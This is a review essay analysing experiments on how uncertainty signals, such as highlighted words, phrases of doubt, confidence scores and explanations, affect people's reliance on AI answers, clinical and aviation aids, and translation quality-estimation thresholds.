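In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) first measured how people do without quality scores or error highlights. They asked 90 online workers to decide which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and 51 used a tool that passed their questions to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. On four easy comparisons, people were right 92% of the time with the search engine and 95% with the model, and they took about half as long with the model. The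 fifth comparison included a Toyota for which the model often gave the cargo space with the seats up instead of down. On that comparison, accuracy was 93% with the search engine and 47% with the model.

The 47% figure overstates how alert people were, because not everyone received the wrong information. The model gave correct information to 24 people, who all chose the right car, and wrong information to 27, who all missed the error and chose the wrong one. Afterwards, users of the model rated their results as no less reliable than users of the search engine did.

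In a second experiment, 120 new participants used a tool based on the older GPT-3, which let the researchers see the probability the model gave each figure. One group saw plain answers. A second saw figures with a probability of 50% or less in red, and a third also saw the remaining figures in green. The model was likely to make an error only on the third of three comparisons.

| Third comparison | No colours | Red only | Red and green |
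|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right car | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Average number of queries | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

Both gains in accuracy were statistically significant, and people who saw the colours did about as well on the two easy comparisons as those who did not. Those with colours therefore caught more errors without rejecting more correct answers.

But the colours were close to a best case. The researchers gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first one on the third comparison. Before that query, the figures were mostly correct and the model assigned them a high probability. The query itself often produced a wrong figure to which the model assigned a low probability, and anyone who asked again got the correct figure. Spatharioti and colleagues don't report the colours' precision or recall. Since people seldom saw a correct figure in red, the experiment can't show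 how much harm false flags would do.

Even with such favourable colours, many people didn't check the model's answers. On the third comparison, 31 people with colours began by asking the model for the whole comparison at once, and only 15 of them asked a meaningful follow-up question. On the second comparison, where the first answer was usually right, 5 of 24 asked one.

### Warnings on harder questions

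Highlighting did less well in a test by Bo, Wan and Anderson (*To Rely or Not to Rely?*, 2024). They gave 400 people two difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and asked them to estimate the number of beans in two photos of jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers had prepared good and bad advice for every question and assigned it at random.

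One group saw the advice unchanged, and a second saw it with a disclaimer that they should verify it. A third saw words marked in red if their probability was below about 37%, or in pink if it was below about 61%. The fourth got an "implicit answer", which gave arguments for an answer without stating it or, for the beans, left out the final calculation.

The table shows how often people followed advice that differed from their first answer. For the beans, following means moving more than halfway towards the suggested number.

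| | LSAT: good advice | LSAT: bad advice | Beans: good advice | Beans: bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the LSAT questions, highlighting reduced over-reliance from 56% to 38% (p = 0.01). Under-reliance rose from 34% to 48%, but this change was not significant (p = 0.1). In signal detection terms, people mainly raised their cutoff for accepting advice, while their sensitivity (d′) barely changed, from 0.26 to 0.36.

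In the bean task, highlighting made little difference to how many people moved more than halfway toward the suggested number. But fewer people adopted the number outright, doing so with 30% of good advice instead of 47%, and with 23% of bad advice instead of 32%. The implicit answer had the worst effect on this task, because people followed good and bad advice equally often. They had to do the last calculation themselves, and some may have decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

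Only the disclaimer reduced both kinds of mistake on the LSAT questions. Bo and colleagues divide the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice, and this ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). The result is hard to believe because the same disclaimer appeared under good and bad advice, so it gave no hint of which to reject. It may have made people read more carefully, but it added the least time of the three changes. It also did not significantly improve the ratio on the bean task. The researchers tested the ratio twelve times across both tasks without correcting for the number of tests, so one result at p = 0.04 could easily be chance.

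None of the changes significantly improved the final answers. After seeing the advice, people got 46% of the LSAT questions right. They would have gotten 62% right if they had always known whether to trust the model or themselves.

Two differences may explain why highlighting worked for cars and not here. First, a red number is a single fact that people can look up, whereas an improbable word in an argument, as in computer code, is often not a mistake. An argument can also be wrong even when every word in it is probable. Second, Bo and colleagues asked people not to consult other sources, so anyone who doubted the model's answer could only fall back on their own first answer, which was right 36% of the time on the LSAT questions.

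People who saw the highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the control group did, and said it gave them less confidence. But on individual LSAT questions, their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones.

### Phrases of doubt

A chatbot can also put its uncertainty into words. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions too hard for most laypeople. Everyone could search the internet. One group had no AI, and the others saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. In two groups, half of the answers began by expressing doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but...").

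People were right 64% of the time with plain answers, 68% with answers that expressed doubt impersonally, and 73% with answers that expressed doubt in the first person. Only the gain from first-person doubt was significant. People without the AI did best, at 74%, which is less surprising given that the AI was wrong half of the time.

The next table separates the questions by whether the AI was right. The estimates for the groups with doubt come from separate statistical models, so comparisons with the first two rows are rough.

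| | Person right when the AI was right | Person right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| Plain answers | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, answers without doubt | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, answers with doubt | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, answers without doubt | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group, answers with doubt | 83% | 48% |

Both expressions of doubt led people to reject more wrong answers, but also more right ones. The researchers chose at random which answers would open with doubt, so its presence was unrelated to whether an answer was wrong. It could help people tell right answers from wrong ones only by prompting them to look for better evidence. It did so to some extent, as people in the first-person group reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of the answers with doubt and 23% of those without.

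Kim and colleagues conclude that wording matters and that the first person has the stronger effect, but the evidence for this is weak. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, and the impersonal phrase had the larger effect on the answers it was attached to. It reduced agreement with the AI from 85% to 71%, while the first-person phrase reduced it from 80% to 73%. The first-person group stands out mainly because it did well even on answers that expressed no doubt. Perhaps an occasional "I'm not sure" made people warier of every answer, or perhaps that group happened to include more careful people. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again.

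The table shows no sign that people trust an answer more when it lacks the usual phrase of doubt. Neither group was worse at rejecting wrong answers that lacked the phrase than people who never saw one. But doubt was expressed on a random half of the answers, so people had little reason to read anything into its absence.

Phrases of doubt should be more useful if they appear when the model is uncertain. Steyvers and colleagues tested this in 2025 in *What large language models know and what people think they know*. With the model's usual explanations, people overestimated how often its answers were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, people's confidence became more realistic, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

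### Colouring every phrase

If a reliable source text is available, a program can score how factual each part of an answer is by comparing it with the source, then colour the answer by score. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) asked 208 IBM employees, split equally between two experiments, how they would like to see these scores. Participants saw a question, a source text and an answer that contained errors. They rated the plain answer first and then six marked versions of it. The marked versions coloured everything on a scale from red to green, coloured only the doubtful parts, or added numerical scores, and each style was applied either to whole phrases or to single terms.

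People liked coloured phrases best, and these also raised their trust in the system, from 2.6 to 3.3 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and from 2.8 to 3.7 in the second. Coloured phrases made it easier to judge the answer's accuracy in the first experiment (4.7 versus 4.3, p = 0.03), but the gain in the second was smaller and not significant (5.0 versus 4.8, p = 0.27). Numerical scores on single terms made the task feel harder in the second experiment, lowering the ease rating from 4.8 to 3.6.

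Participants didn't have to find errors, so these ratings don't show whether the colours help people catch them. The colours were also unrealistically accurate, because the researchers wrote the first set of scores by hand and calculated the second by comparing the altered answer with the correct original. In the car experiment, which did measure decisions, adding green to red raised accuracy only from 53% to 58%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

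It isn't clear that trust should rise when about half of an answer is wrong. Do and colleagues suggest that the colours calibrated people's trust, because those who had thought the plain answer accurate trusted the system less after seeing the colours, while the others trusted it more. But only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had thought the answer accurate. People selected for unusually high ratings also tend to give lower ones the next time, even if nothing has changed.

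### Whole answers, reasoning steps or words

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared uncertainty signals at different levels of detail, using medical questions like those Kim and colleagues used. Four groups of 48 people saw the same answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. The first group saw no signal, and the second saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own score. The fourth saw the answer with improbable words shaded in red.

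| Signal | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

No signal improved accuracy. The shaded words significantly increased agreement with the model, by about six points on both right and wrong answers. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, marks on improbable words had made people more cautious. The results may differ because models give most of their words a high probability, so a text with only a few dark patches can look safe. In both experiments, the marks changed how much people trusted the model but did not help them judge when to trust it.

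People who saw the diagram, by contrast, opened the links in the answer for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% without a signal, and searched the web less often. They were no less accurate, perhaps because these questions were hard to check anyway. One participant who reported searching the web carefully and felt very confident got half of the answers right. A signal that discourages searching could do real harm on questions that a search would settle.

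### Explaining the doubt

People might make better use of uncertainty if they knew the reason for it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people factual claims, each with an AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents before deciding whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also read an explanation of the uncertainty, another read an explanation of the verdict, and the third got no explanation.

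| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty explained | 71% | 32% |
| Verdict explained | 76% | 39% |
| Percentage only | 73% | 36% |

The groups did not differ significantly, and the gap between the two columns is 37 to 39 points in every group. Explaining the uncertainty may have made people slightly more reluctant to use any verdict.

The explanations weren't easy to follow. One concerned the claim that a windmill never produces as much energy as it took to build. It listed a contradiction in the evidence as raising the AI's certainty, and phrases the evidence shared with the claim as lowering it. People said they had used the evidence itself in 68% of their decisions, more often than anything else on the screen. In the group shown only a percentage, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% in the groups shown explanations. Reading the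 evidence may have made up for the missing explanations.

The certainty percentages couldn't have helped anyone, because the researchers had picked equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts at both high and low certainty. People still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones.

Explanations helped more when they concerned a specific error. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 18 people checked two long answers from a language model and were allowed only five checks per answer. For one answer, each sentence had a label showing whether its support was low, medium or high. For the other, the tool listed doubtful points in order of priority, each with a possible error (such as two places being confused) and a suggested way to check it.

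With the list, people finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. On average, they spent 0.13 of their five checks on text that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with the sentence labels. (An average of exactly 1.75 is impossible with 18 people, so these figures apparently come from 16.) Their judgements of the points they checked were right 72.5% of the time instead of 62.5%, but this difference was not significant. The tool helped people choose what to check, but there is no clear evidence that it helped them decide whether what they checked was true. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of finer marks, explanations and ranking. The list must have been very accurate, far more so than the programs that marked translation errors, since people who followed it almost always checked text that contained a real error.

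Several participants worried about the unmarked text. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another spent extra time looking for problems outside the marks, which uses up some of the time the marks save. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of short passages, points out a weakness of uncertainty signals that compare several answers to the same question. If the model repeats the same false claim every time, its uncertainty appears very low, and the claim stays unmarked.

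### The price of caution

In these experiments, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the signal differed between the two. The coloured car figures are the clearest example, followed by the wording that Steyvers and colleagues matched to the model's confidence. People who responded to the random phrases of doubt or the balanced certainty percentages could only accept fewer right and wrong answers alike, unless their doubts led them to a better source. The highlighted LSAT advice had much the same effect, while the shaded words in the medical answers had the opposite effect. These results are evidence against weak signals, but they don't show that an accurate signal would fail.

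Whether extra caution improves people's overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person doubt lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. For impersonal doubt, the figures were 11.7 and 15.2 points. If people reacted the same way to a better AI, adding a phrase of doubt to every answer would change their overall accuracy as follows.

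| Share of the AI's answers that are right | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +2.7 points | +1.8 points |
| 75% | −0.2 points | −5.0 points |
| 90% | −1.9 points | −9.0 points |

Most of these experiments made about half of the answers wrong, which makes any signal that encourages caution look more helpful than it would be with a more accurate AI. The 2026 experiments also used small or older models, which make more errors than the best current ones. Even with an AI that is right 90% of the time, first-person doubt on every answer does more good than harm if accepting a wrong answer is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right one. For impersonal doubt, the threshold is about seven times.

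A signal that tracks errors does much less harm. Suppose the same AI began 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones with first-person doubt, for a recall of 60% and a precision of 40%. In every 1,000 answers, people would then avoid about five wrong ones and reject about three more right ones. This improvement of 0.2 points would be far too small for any of these experiments to detect.

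## Experiments with confidence scores beside a recommendation

The certainty percentages in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues were unrelated to whether the AI was right. A percentage that tracks accuracy should be more useful, especially when a system recommends one of a few possible decisions, such as calling a tumour benign or malignant. People can then follow the recommendation when the percentage is high and keep their own decision when it is low.

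### Trusting the system at the right times

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this with 72 online workers, who guessed whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and, for each fact, how many in ten people who shared it earned that much. After 20 practice cases, they did 40 more for money. In each case they guessed, received information about the AI, chose between their own guess and the AI's, and then learned the right answer.

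Half of the workers saw the AI's confidence, shown as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. Some workers also saw the AI's guess, while others had to decide whether to leave the case to the AI without seeing its guess. The researchers used equal numbers of cases from five levels of confidence, from 50–60% up to 90–100%.

Workers who didn't see the AI's confidence score used the AI about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw the score used the AI significantly more when it was above 80%, and seemed to use it slightly less when the score was below 60%. They did this even when they couldn't see the AI's guess. So showing the score made people trust the system more when it deserved more trust.

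But the workers' final decisions were not significantly more accurate. Workers were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time. The AI was more accurate than the workers at every confidence level, although its lead was smaller when its confidence was low. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, so overriding it whenever its confidence was low did not improve their accuracy.

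A rough calculation shows how little they could expect to gain. The AI was well calibrated, so its accuracy at the five levels must have been about 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%. Suppose that the workers' accuracy was 52%, 58%, 65%, 72% and 78%, which gives the right average. If they adopt the AI's answer in a share s of disagreements, without knowing which of those it got right, their final accuracy at each level is

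own accuracy + s × (AI's accuracy − own accuracy)

If seeing the confidence raises s by 30 percentage points at the top two confidence levels, accuracy rises by 3.9 and 5.1 points at those levels, but by only 1.8 points over all five. Chance would typically make two groups of 36 people differ by almost that much, so the experiment could easily have missed such a gain. A worker who ignored the confidence and always followed the AI's recommendation would have gained 10 points.

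In a second experiment, nine more people saw a chart of how much each attribute had contributed to the AI's prediction. The chart had no detectable effect on when they used the AI or on their accuracy, though an experiment with nine people could detect only a large effect on accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such charts look sensible whether the AI's confidence is high or low. For example, being married often counted towards a high income even in low-confidence predictions.

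### Misjudging one's own accuracy

To decide whether to override a system, people need to know how likely they are to be right themselves. Suppose an AI reports 70% confidence in cases that a person gets right about 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the AI is right in 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of these cases, and only the person is right in 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%, so the AI is right in 61% of their disagreements. If the person believes they are right 80% of the time, the same calculation gives 14% for the AI and 24% for themselves. They will then keep their own answer, which is right in only 39% of disagreements, even though the AI's confidence score was accurate.

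*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem with the same income task. In the first experiment, 94 people judged 20 cases and stated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and made a final decision. The AI was right in 15 cases, and its confidence was calibrated. The 50 people who saw this confidence had lower over-reliance and higher under-reliance than the 44 who didn't, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Ma and colleagues don't report the size of either difference in reliance. With 15 right answers and 5 wrong ones, a fall of three percentage points in over-reliance offsets a rise of one point in under-reliance.

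People made more wrong final decisions when they had been sure of a wrong first guess or unsure of a right one. Those who judged their own accuracy worse also over-relied and under-relied on the recommendations more (correlations of 0.34 and 0.40). But Ma and colleagues counted every wrong final decision as either over-reliance or under-reliance, even when the person's first guess was already wrong. People who were bad at the task would therefore score high on both.

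The researchers then looked for ways to make people's confidence in themselves better match their accuracy. In an experiment without AI advice, 241 people judged more cases. Having to argue against their own guess helped, and so did first doing 20 practice cases with feedback on their accuracy and confidence. Betting on their guesses didn't help.

In a last experiment, 57 people received the feedback training before working with the AI and 60 did not. The trained group's final decisions were more accurate than the AI's 75%, but the untrained group's were not. The training may have helped by improving self-knowledge, but its 20 practice cases with the right answers also teach people the task. The trained group's first guesses were right 78% of the time, and the AI's advice did not significantly improve that accuracy. When they disagreed with the AI, their final decisions were not significantly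 more accurate than those of the untrained group.

The training did make people more likely to follow whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. They made fewer errors when the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but more when it was unsure and right or confident and wrong, as even a calibrated AI will sometimes be.

People's confidence can also drift towards the AI's. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people judge 40 incomes alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was also 80%. While people worked with the AI, their average confidence in their own guesses moved closer to the AI's, and it stayed closer afterwards. The effect was weaker among people who learned the right answer after each case. People were right only 64% of the time on their own, so anyone whose confidence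 rose to 80% was overconfident. Every group worked with the AI, so growing familiarity with the task may explain part of the change.

Li and colleagues asked for people's confidence before showing the AI's in each case. Asking first, as the theory of human-aligned confidence requires, therefore doesn't keep the two independent. Even an uninformative AI confidence figure may affect people's confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives further results from what appears to be Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. People rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low, a statistically significant difference.

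### Clinicians reading breast scans

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested confidence scores on 28 clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists. The clinicians classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, in five rounds of ten images. They worked alone in the first round and saw the AI's diagnosis in the second. The third round added the AI's probability for each diagnosis, the fourth added the suspected location of the tumour, and the fifth added areas of high and low confidence within the image.

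The researchers called a score high if the AI gave its diagnosis a probability of at least 90%, and low otherwise. The table shows their reported effects and p-values for high and low scores, each compared with the AI's diagnosis alone.

| | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (five-point scale) | −0.16 (p = 0.023) | +0.10 (p = 0.169) |
| Agreement with the AI (five-point scale) | −0.19 (p = 0.005) | +0.11 (p = 0.121) |
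| Diagnostic accuracy | −8.7 points (p = 0.675) | −1.5 points (p = 0.020) |
| Time per image | +50% (p = 0.009) | −5% (p = 0.818) |

Rezaeian and colleagues write in their abstract that high scores "substantially increased trust" and reduced accuracy through over-reliance. But trust rose by a tenth of a point, and neither that increase nor the increase in agreement was significant. The evidence on low scores is better. When scores were low, clinicians trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer.

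The accuracy figures are probably misprinted. A fall of 8.7 points is unlikely to be insignificant if a fall of 1.5 points among the same clinicians is significant. The printed numbers imply standard errors of about 21 points for low scores and 0.6 for high ones, whereas the two standard errors are nearly equal in every other row. If the two effects were printed in the wrong columns, the standard errors become 3.6 and 3.7 points, which fits the pattern. Accuracy would then have fallen significantly when scores were high, by 8.7 points from about 74%.

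Even so, the scores may not have caused the fall. Everyone went through the rounds in the same order, and the images with scores came from later rounds than those without. Images that the AI was unsure about were probably harder, which could explain the extra time. Over-reliance can lower accuracy only where the AI is less accurate than the clinicians. The AI was right about 81% of the time overall, but the paper doesn't show how often it was right when its score was high.

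Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that confidence scores raised stress, but the increase when the probabilities were added, 0.21 points on a five-point scale, was not significant. The only significant increase, 0.39 points, came in the round that added tumour locations. None of the additions significantly changed how mentally demanding the clinicians found the task.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

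A score may help on one task and not on another. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave students LSAT logic questions and visual puzzles in which they had to choose the missing picture in a pattern. Groups of 20 students each answered ten questions. The AI got six of the ten right on both tasks.

On the visual puzzles, students were right 25% of the time without AI and between 54% and 61% of the time with it. Those who saw the AI's probability for each option did best, at 60.5%, but not significantly better than those who saw only its answer. They corrected 38% of the AI's errors, compared with 16% for students who read an explanation by a language model. The differences in correction rates between groups just missed significance (p = 0.055).

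On the LSAT questions, the explanations did far better than the probabilities.

| What students saw | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

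Students with the AI's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and the only ones to beat the AI's own 60%. (The paper prints identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for correcting errors, so one of the two must be a copying mistake.)

The two tasks used different models, whose probabilities differed in quality, so the results don't show that probabilities work better for pictures and explanations for words. On the puzzles, the model often spread its probability over several options, so students could at least see that the answer was uncertain. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, and students can't check a figure of 99% for flaws as they can a written argument.

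Students also made poor use of the better probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the puzzles would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if a simple rule had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the student's answer. They applied this rule afterwards to the same students' answers, so it might do less well with new ones.

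One reason may be that people rely heavily on their own confidence. In a preliminary study, 27 students solved puzzles before seeing the AI's answer. When it contradicted theirs, they adopted it 82% of the time if they had been least confident and 36% if they had been most confident.

People can also give other evidence about the AI more weight than its confidence. In a question-answering game in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, while explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which stated confidence affected whether people believed an answer, but the AI's accuracy, as they had observed it, had more effect on whether they accepted the answer.

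### Pilots and ice

The clearest success comes from aviation, where systems can detect ice that might make an aircraft stall and help the pilot respond. *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* reports a simulator experiment in which nine pilots flew without an aid, nine with a display of the aircraft's condition, and nine with a display of instructions. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice better. Inaccurate information made them perform worse than pilots with no aid, especially when it came as an instruction.

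In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested whether a changing confidence display could prevent this. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid that was sometimes wrong. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and half saw its confidence continually updated. Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

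Both groups had the same aid and knew something about its reliability, so the benefit seems to come from learning when to doubt it. Doubt was probably more useful to these pilots than to the workers who guessed incomes. A pilot who distrusted the aid could watch how the aircraft behaved and change what they were doing, while the workers learned the right answer only after their choice was final. The pilots could also draw on their own expertise.

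### What the person knows

A confidence score is most useful to someone who does well on the cases the system often gets wrong. The AI in the income example is right 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% or 95% of the time, depending on its confidence. The table shows the accuracy different people could reach by using its answer only at the confidence levels where it is more accurate than they are.

| Person's own accuracy | Average alone | With the best use of the score | Gain over the better of the two |
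|---|---|---|---|
| From 52% to 78%, lowest where the AI is unsure | 65% | 75% | None |
| 65% at every level | 65% | 77% | 2 points |
| 75% at every level | 75% | 81% | 6 points |
| 90% at every level | 90% | 91% | 1 point |

The people in the first two rows are equally accurate on average, but only those in the second row can gain from the score, because they don't tend to make errors on the same cases as the AI. Someone much more accurate than the AI gains little from the score and has more to lose by switching away from a right answer. This may explain why the fluent French speakers in Han and colleagues' experiment scored lower when they saw error highlights.

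Zhang and colleagues tried to give people information that the AI lacked. Half of their workers used a version of the AI that ignored marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and were told on screen that they had this extra information. Having it made no significant difference to how often they used the AI or to the effect of showing its confidence. But this was a weak test of different expertise, because the AI was almost as accurate on ordinary cases without marital status (83%) as with it (84%), so the extra information was of little use.

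Radiologists have a more substantial advantage because they can see a patient's clinical history. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays, with or without an AI's probability for each disease, and with or without the clinical history. The AI had learned from about 250,000 X-rays but had no access to the histories. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the combined judgement of five experienced specialists.

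The clinical history made the radiologists more accurate, but on average the AI's probabilities did not, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The probabilities improved accuracy when the AI was very confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. They also made unsure radiologists more accurate and confident ones less accurate. This experiment compared probabilities with no AI at all, so it doesn't show what probabilities add to a bare recommendation.

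According to Agarwal and colleagues, the radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight and wrongly treated it as independent of their own. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds, sees a shadow on the X-ray and puts the odds of disease at 2 to 1. If the AI gives the same odds because of the same shadow, it adds no information, and the probability of disease is still 67%. A radiologist who treats the AI's opinion as separate evidence will double the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

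The researchers show mathematically that counting the same evidence twice can leave people worse off than they would be without the AI, whereas giving the AI too little weight only wastes some of its value. Double counting is also hard to avoid, because people can't tell from a probability on a screen which features of the X-ray it depends on.

They then calculated who should decide each case, accounting for the cost of the radiologists' time. For most patients, the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. It was seldom a radiologist who could see the AI's probabilities. If radiologists could learn to combine those probabilities correctly with their own information, working with the AI would be the best choice for many more patients.

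## Evidence from working systems, surveys and interviews

Some translation and software companies set a threshold and send output that scores above it to the user unchecked, instead of showing the score to an editor. The calculations of Agarwal and colleagues similarly favour leaving some X-rays entirely to the machine.

In the formula for D, this makes u zero, because people can't catch errors in text they don't read. The share of errors caught therefore can't exceed the signal's recall. But the company saves all the time it would take to read the text, not just the few seconds a flag might save an editor.

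### What a threshold saves and what it lets through

The APE-QUEST project measured both sides of this trade-off. *Validating Quality Estimation in a Computer-Aided Translation Workflow* (Alva-Manchego, Specia and colleagues, 2021) used English consumer complaints that a European public body needed to understand in Dutch and French. Professional translators corrected every machine translation, and others judged whether the raw and corrected versions were acceptable for this purpose. The researchers then calculated what would have happened if sentences with a QE score above a cutoff had skipped correction. The last column of the table shows the expected result of skipping sentences at random until the same amount of time is saved.

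| Language and cutoff | Sentences nobody checks | Editing time saved | Acceptable translations | Acceptable with random skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, 0.95 | 5% | 3% | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| Dutch, 0.90 | 44% | 36% | 83.9% | 82.1% |
| Dutch, 0.85 | 78% | 74% | 67.3% | 65.5% |
| French, 0.95 | 4% | 3% | 93.1% | 92.5% |
| French, 0.90 | 19% | 27% | 90.7% | 82.1% |
| French, 0.85 | 39% | 48% | 83.8% | 72.7% |

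When translators corrected everything, 97.7% of the Dutch and 93.8% of the French translations were acceptable. Alva-Manchego and colleagues conclude that a suitable cutoff can save time while keeping quality about the same. For the complaints, that cutoff was 0.95, which saved only 3%.

The Dutch scores were barely better than chance. At a cutoff of 0.90, about 445 of every 1,000 sentences would go unchecked, and roughly 150 of those would be unacceptable, which is about a third of all the bad translations. Higher-scoring sentences did tend to be better, but they were also quicker to correct, so skipping them saved less time. The French scores were much more useful. In an earlier test, they had also correlated more closely with the actual amount of editing (0.69, compared with 0.51 for Dutch).

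A threshold does less harm to quality when the machine translation is already good. On text from the same body's website, which had to be fit to publish, 91% of the raw Dutch translations were acceptable. A cutoff of 0.90 saved two-thirds of the editing time and seems to have left five unacceptable sentences out of 95 instead of two. In French, raters accepted more of the raw translations (86%) than of the corrected ones (81%). The researchers suspect that the raters disagreed with each other, so differences of a few sentences are uncertain.

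They also tried perfect scores, calculated from the translators' actual edits. At a cutoff of 0.90, these cut the time by only 10% for the Dutch complaints and 3% for the French, with almost no loss of quality. The savings were small because translators changed 86% of the Dutch sentences, although only 46% were unacceptable. A score that predicts editing, as HTER-based scores do, will send many acceptable sentences to an editor, who then finds something to change. A score that predicted acceptability could in principle save far more time.

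### Thresholds in commercial translation

Welocalize, a large translation company, uses scores to decide which segments can skip review. Zaikis, Biondo and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Similarity Is Not Quality Estimation*, tested its scoring methods on 10,000 segments from six client accounts. Human reviewers had judged 41% of the segments acceptable. A dedicated QE model scored an acceptable segment above an unacceptable one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The cheaper method that had replaced it also reached 63%, and a new model trained on the company's own data reached 75%.

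The company required that at least 80% of automatically approved segments be acceptable, a lenient standard that allows up to one in five to be faulty. The cheaper method could meet it for only one of the six accounts, and the new model for two. Even in the best account, the new model approved only 35% of the words. In one account, 78% of the segments were acceptable to begin with, so approving everything would almost have met the requirement. The researchers work for Welocalize, but they have little reason to exaggerate results this poor.

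Companies that sell quality estimation give more favourable figures. Pangeanic's *MTQE Benchmark Whitepaper* reports that its system accepted 1.1% of known bad translations. That figure means little without the share of good translations that the system blocked, because a system that blocked everything would accept no bad ones. TAUS's *Quality estimation a smart filter for cost effective translation workflows* promises savings of 70–90% in what it calls a real-world example, but the example begins with "Imagine", which suggests that it is hypothetical. Some commercial sources are sceptical, including Logrus Global's *Hard fact*, which cites data from a client that translates billions of words a year and argues that predicting the quality of individual segments doesn't work.

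It is easier to establish how widely quality scores are used than whether they help. Tamchyna (2021), in *Deploying MT Quality Estimation on a large scale*, reported that the translation platform Memsource was scoring about 10 million segments a month. Customers could use the scores to skip editing, help translators decide whether to start from scratch, forecast savings, and calculate translators' pay. When scores affect their pay, translators have a reason to distrust a high score even if it is accurate. Tamchyna also argued that completely accurate prediction is impossible because some translators edit much more than others.

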